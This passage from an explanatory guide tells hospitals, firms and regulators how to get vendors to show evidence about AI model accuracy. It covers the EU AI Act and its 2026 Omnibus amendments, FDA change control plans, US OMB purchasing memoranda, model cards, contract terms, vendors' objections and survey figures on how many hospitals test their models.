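Reviewers most often need a statistician, who can decide how many cases a local test requires and whether a difference between two groups could be due to chance. A machine-learning specialist is more useful for checking whether test cases leaked into the training data, or for designing a test of a suspected shortcut. In the chest X-ray example, a nurse thought of the port, but someone with technical knowledge had to suggest editing a second patch as a comparison. Without that comparison, the committee couldn't have told whether the scores fell because the port was gone or because editing had damaged the image.

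Some products justify a specialist from the start, including any model that acts without a person checking its output or whose errors could do serious harm before anyone notices them. A specialist is also justified if the vendor's figures contradict the buyer's own, or if the vendor answers a plain question in technical language and can't put the answer more simply. In the last case, it may be enough to bring someone to meetings who can translate the vocabulary, as Hoerl and Redman suggest managers do.

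The specialist should have no financial tie to the vendor and should get a specific question, such as "Are 67 cancers enough to tell whether the model works on our second type of scanner?" That might take an hour to answer, while "Is this model any good?" could take weeks and lead to a report that the committee can't use.

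## What can a buyer or regulator oblige a vendor to show?

In autumn 2026, most buyers can get the answers they need from a vendor only by requiring them in the contract. A European Union (EU) law will entitle users of some models to information about accuracy, but that part doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, the most detailed purchasing rules bind federal agencies, so private hospitals and firms have to negotiate for themselves.

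### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must come with instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online copy of the current text, lists what vendors must put in them. These items matter most to a reviewer:

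| What the instructions must contain | What it helps a reviewer judge |
|---|---|
| The accuracy the vendor measured and expects, and how it measured it | Whether the test resembled the buyer's use |
| Known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy | Distribution shift and drift |
| "When appropriate", performance for particular groups | Shifts that harm one group |
| "When appropriate", specifications for the input data or other relevant information about the training and test data | Distribution shift |
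| Changes to the system that the vendor planned before its first official assessment | Updates |
| Expected lifetime and maintenance, including software updates | Drift |

"When appropriate" gives vendors room to leave out the results by group, which are often the least flattering. Article 13 also doesn't mention shortcuts. If a vendor knows that a chemotherapy port raises its model's scores, it would presumably have to disclose this as a known circumstance. A vendor that never tested for shortcuts would have no such circumstance to disclose, though a regulator could argue that the problem was foreseeable. Because the instructions come with the product, a committee that wants to read them before signing has to ask for them.

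Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Finck (2025), a legal analysis of the robustness and cybersecurity requirements, concludes that they require resilience against disruptions to performance, and identifies shortcomings in the provisions. On that reading, a model that fails whenever a hospital updates its scanners would be hard to defend. Technical standards, which are late, will partly determine how large a fall in accuracy breaks the rule.

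After a sale, Article 72 requires the vendor to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). This comes close to a duty to look for drift. But the data "may be provided" by the organisations that use the system. If no hospital sends back its patients' diagnoses, the vendor may know how many alerts its model raised but not how many were correct.

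The vendor's monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation the Act requires so that authorities and official assessors can check compliance. A regulator can therefore read the plan, but Article 72 does not give a hospital committee the right to see it or the monitoring results.

### Later dates and exemptions for older models

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Omnibus, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main duties, citing the late standards as one reason. Articles 13 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that score loan applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products such as medical devices.

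The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 72 in the same way. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* interprets its monitoring duty as applying to many regulated products since 2 August 2026. If that is right, vendors of those products must already monitor whether they meet requirements that don't yet apply. The Omnibus also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so a vendor could argue that the duty has no practical effect yet, and a buyer can't count on defeating that argument.

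The Commission was due to issue detailed rules for vendors' plans by February 2026, with a template and a list of what a plan must include. Under the Omnibus, it instead has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template.

The main duties do not apply to models put on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private clinic that buys a model in 2026 might therefore never receive the Article 13 information. The exemption is poorly suited to drift, which can make a model less accurate without any change to its design.

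For medical devices, even the content of the duties is unsettled, because the Commission can limit Articles 13 and 15 where other product laws protect people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify where.

One amendment should help buyers whose vendor built its product on another company's model. It requires the vendor and its supplier to agree in writing what information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the Act, and either can be fined for failing to do so. Vendors will then have less excuse for not knowing what the model was trained on, although the supplier's duty is to the vendor and not to the vendor's customers.

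### Medical AI and the FDA

The FDA reviews many medical AI products before they go on sale in the United States. A vendor can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, describing the updates it expects to make later. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, a plan should describe the planned changes, explain how the vendor will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the vendor can make those changes without a new application.

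Suppose the FDA has authorised a vendor's plan to retrain an X-ray model each year on images from new scanners and release the new version only if its sensitivity stays above 85% on a fixed test set. The vendor can then respond quickly to new equipment. But each new version could reach a hospital without a separate FDA review, and could pass the vendor's test while doing worse on that hospital's patients. The hospital needs advance notice of each update so it can run its own test.

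These plans are optional, and they govern changes to the model, not changes in the world around it. A vendor without a plan can leave its model unchanged for ten years, and the change-control rules don't require it to check for drift. The rules also don't require a test for shortcuts in the current version.

In January 2025, the FDA recommended in draft guidance that vendors describe how they would monitor performance after launch. Later that year, it asked for public comment on how to measure performance in real use. Neither obliges vendors to do anything. The FDA can demand evidence from a vendor during a review, but a hospital can't use that power itself.

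### US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda in April 2025, one on how agencies use AI and the other on how they buy it. The first, M-25-21, sets its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* notes that M-25-21 presumes AI to be high-impact when it affects patients' diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment.

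Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and assess whether the data behind it suit the purpose. It must also monitor the system on an ongoing basis, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. There are exceptions for small pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work.

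M-25-21 mentions spurious correlations only in a footnote, which warns that a model trained on validation data could learn correlations that make it look accurate in tests but harm its performance in use. It recommends checking that vendors haven't trained on the test data. That check finds leakage, but not shortcuts such as the scanner mark in the invented X-ray data.

M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), sets the rules on purchases. They cover contracts from competitions opened since 30 September 2025, and renewals since then. They exclude national security systems and common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. The OECD's catalogue still listed the memorandum in May 2026 (*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, 2026).

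Contracts under M-25-22 must allow the agency to evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. The agency must choose the test data itself and match them as closely as possible to the data in actual use, and it should prevent the vendor from accessing them. This amounts to local validation, and it addresses distribution shift and drift better than anything a private buyer can demand by law. It won't reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation if that correlation also holds in the agency's own cases.

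### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the model card, a short, standard summary of a model. The card describes the model's intended use, its training and test data, and its limits, and breaks down its performance by factors such as demographic group or camera type. A completed card would answer several of the ten questions in the previous section.

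Few model cards are that complete. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, examined cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often and those on environmental impact, evaluation and limitations least often. A reviewer most needs the sections on evaluation and limitations. Many of these models are free and come from hobbyists or researchers, so the results may not apply to commercial products.

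Vendors completed similar summaries for the GovAI Coalition, but these forms often left out performance results and details of the training data. A company that sells a model may see its data as an advantage over competitors, while developers who give a model away may have little reason to hide how they trained it.

Even a complete model card describes the model only as it was when the card was written. It can't include results for the buyer's own patients, and it will list a shortcut only if the developer has found it. A reviewer should check that the card's version number matches the product being offered, and ask the vendor about any blank sections.

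Some US hospitals have had a legal right to similar information. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required developers of certified health-record software to give users details of the predictive models they supply, including how the developer tested them. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing this requirement, so hospitals should check whether it still applies.

### Contract terms that matter

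Federal agencies have drafted some terms that other buyers can use. The table compares five useful terms with the two memoranda's instructions to agencies.

| Term | What a buyer should ask for | US federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation | A test on the buyer's own cases, with a way out if the model fails | Agencies must test proposed systems as far as practicable |
| Access to results | Scores for every test case, and the vendor's monitoring reports | Vendors must allow time and access for independent tests, and contracts must describe the vendor's own tests |
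| Notice of changes | A fixed number of days' warning, with test results | Agencies should consider requiring notice of new AI features |
| Fixed version | No update until the buyer accepts it, and a way back | Encouraged: new versions meet a standard first, or the vendor restores the old one |
| Right to suspend | The buyer can stop at once and without penalty | Agencies must stop high-impact uses that don't comply |

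The federal wording is weakest on updates, which caused many of the language-model failures described earlier. A clause that covers only "new features" could miss such updates, and would probably have missed the lowered default setting in Claude Code. The clause should cover any change that can alter the output for the same input, including changes to thresholds, default settings and standing instructions.

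Freezing the model version also has drawbacks. The buyer may miss an improvement, the vendor may not want to maintain an old version for years, and security repairs can't always wait for committee approval. A workable compromise is to let the vendor make urgent repairs at once and report them the same day, while other changes wait until the buyer has run both versions on the same cases.

The right to suspend a model should include the right to stop paying for it, because otherwise the hospital's managers will be under pressure to switch it back on. It also shouldn't depend on the hospital first proving a fault, since staff would have to keep using a doubtful model while they investigate. A better trigger is a result that both sides can calculate, such as 20 missed cancers out of 50. Vought also advises agencies to decide in advance, where practicable, what would lead them to retire a system,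 and lists a change in the model's performance as one possible reason.

A buyer should have access to past results as well as current ones. The buyer needs each score, its date and the model version that produced it, kept until the score can be compared with the correct answer. A lender that deletes scores after 30 days can't check them against loans that go bad two years later.

### Vendors' objections

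Vendors often refuse to share information because it is a trade secret. This is a fair reason to withhold source code, and perhaps the exact training recipe, but a poor reason to refuse a test, which needs only inputs and outputs. When agencies can't see a system's code or data, OMB tells them to send the system queries and observe the answers, or to give the vendor test data and get the results back.

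A vendor that is given the test data could train on them before the next test. M-25-22 says that vendors shouldn't have access to data for independent evaluations, which is in tension with the advice in M-25-21. A buyer that has to share the data can send the inputs without the correct answers, calculate the accuracy itself and use new cases next time.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle to finding shortcuts, because a reviewer who doesn't know where the training images came from will struggle to guess what to test. A list of sites, years and scanners, with the share of positive cases at each, would usually be enough and reveals little about how to build the model. A vendor that won't put this list in writing could show it to an independent specialist under a confidentiality agreement.

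Testing also costs money. If an expert needs five minutes to check a case, a local test on 400 cases takes about 33 hours, and a vendor with 200 customers can't design a separate study for each. That may be too much to ask for a tool that sorts routine letters. For a cancer model, 33 hours of testing is a small expense compared with acting on thousands of false alarms. M-25-22 allows a cheaper option, in which the vendor runs the tests and gives the agency enough detail to verify or repeat them if practicable. The EU will let smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

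Privacy can stop either side from sharing what the other needs. A vendor can't measure sensitivity without knowing which patients turned out to be ill, and a hospital can't simply send the vendor their records. The hospital can often calculate sensitivity itself and send only totals, as long as no group is so small that the totals identify someone. Buyers may also fear that a vendor will use their data to improve its product. Under Vought's rules, federal contracts must permanently forbid vendors to train publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent.

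Results by ethnicity or health condition require especially sensitive data, and a vendor may claim that the law prevents it from collecting this data. That claim is now weaker in the EU, because the Omnibus allows vendors and the organisations that use their systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. For example, they have to show that no other data would do, limit who can see the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Most of these organisations are allowed but not required to do this, so a buyer that wants the results still has to ask for them in the contract.

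### How many organisations test their models?

The best figures come from *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. Of the 2,425 hospitals analysed, 65% used predictive models. Among those users, 61% had checked models for accuracy on their own data, or about 40% of all the hospitals, and 44% had checked them for bias.

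Hospitals were more likely to test their models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models. The hospitals least likely to have specialists on staff may therefore be the least likely to find out that a bought model doesn't suit their patients. Of the hospitals that used models, 79% had models from the company that supplied their electronic health records, so a few vendors could help many hospitals by making local tests easy.

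The US health department's analysis of the association's 2024 survey was more encouraging. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and about four in five of those said they evaluated models for accuracy. Hospitals reported on themselves in both years, and the percentages don't show how good the tests were, since a hospital that checked 50 cases could give the same answer as one that checked 5,000. The survey of European radiologists mentioned earlier was less encouraging.

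Evidence from outside medicine is thinner. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, surveyed banks, insurers and other financial firms in 2024. Three quarters of the firms used AI, and a third of their uses came from outside suppliers. 34% of firms said they fully understood the AI they used, and 46% said they partly understood it. The regulators attributed this partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies. These figures don't show how many firms test the models they buy, but a firm has more reason to test a model it only partly understands.
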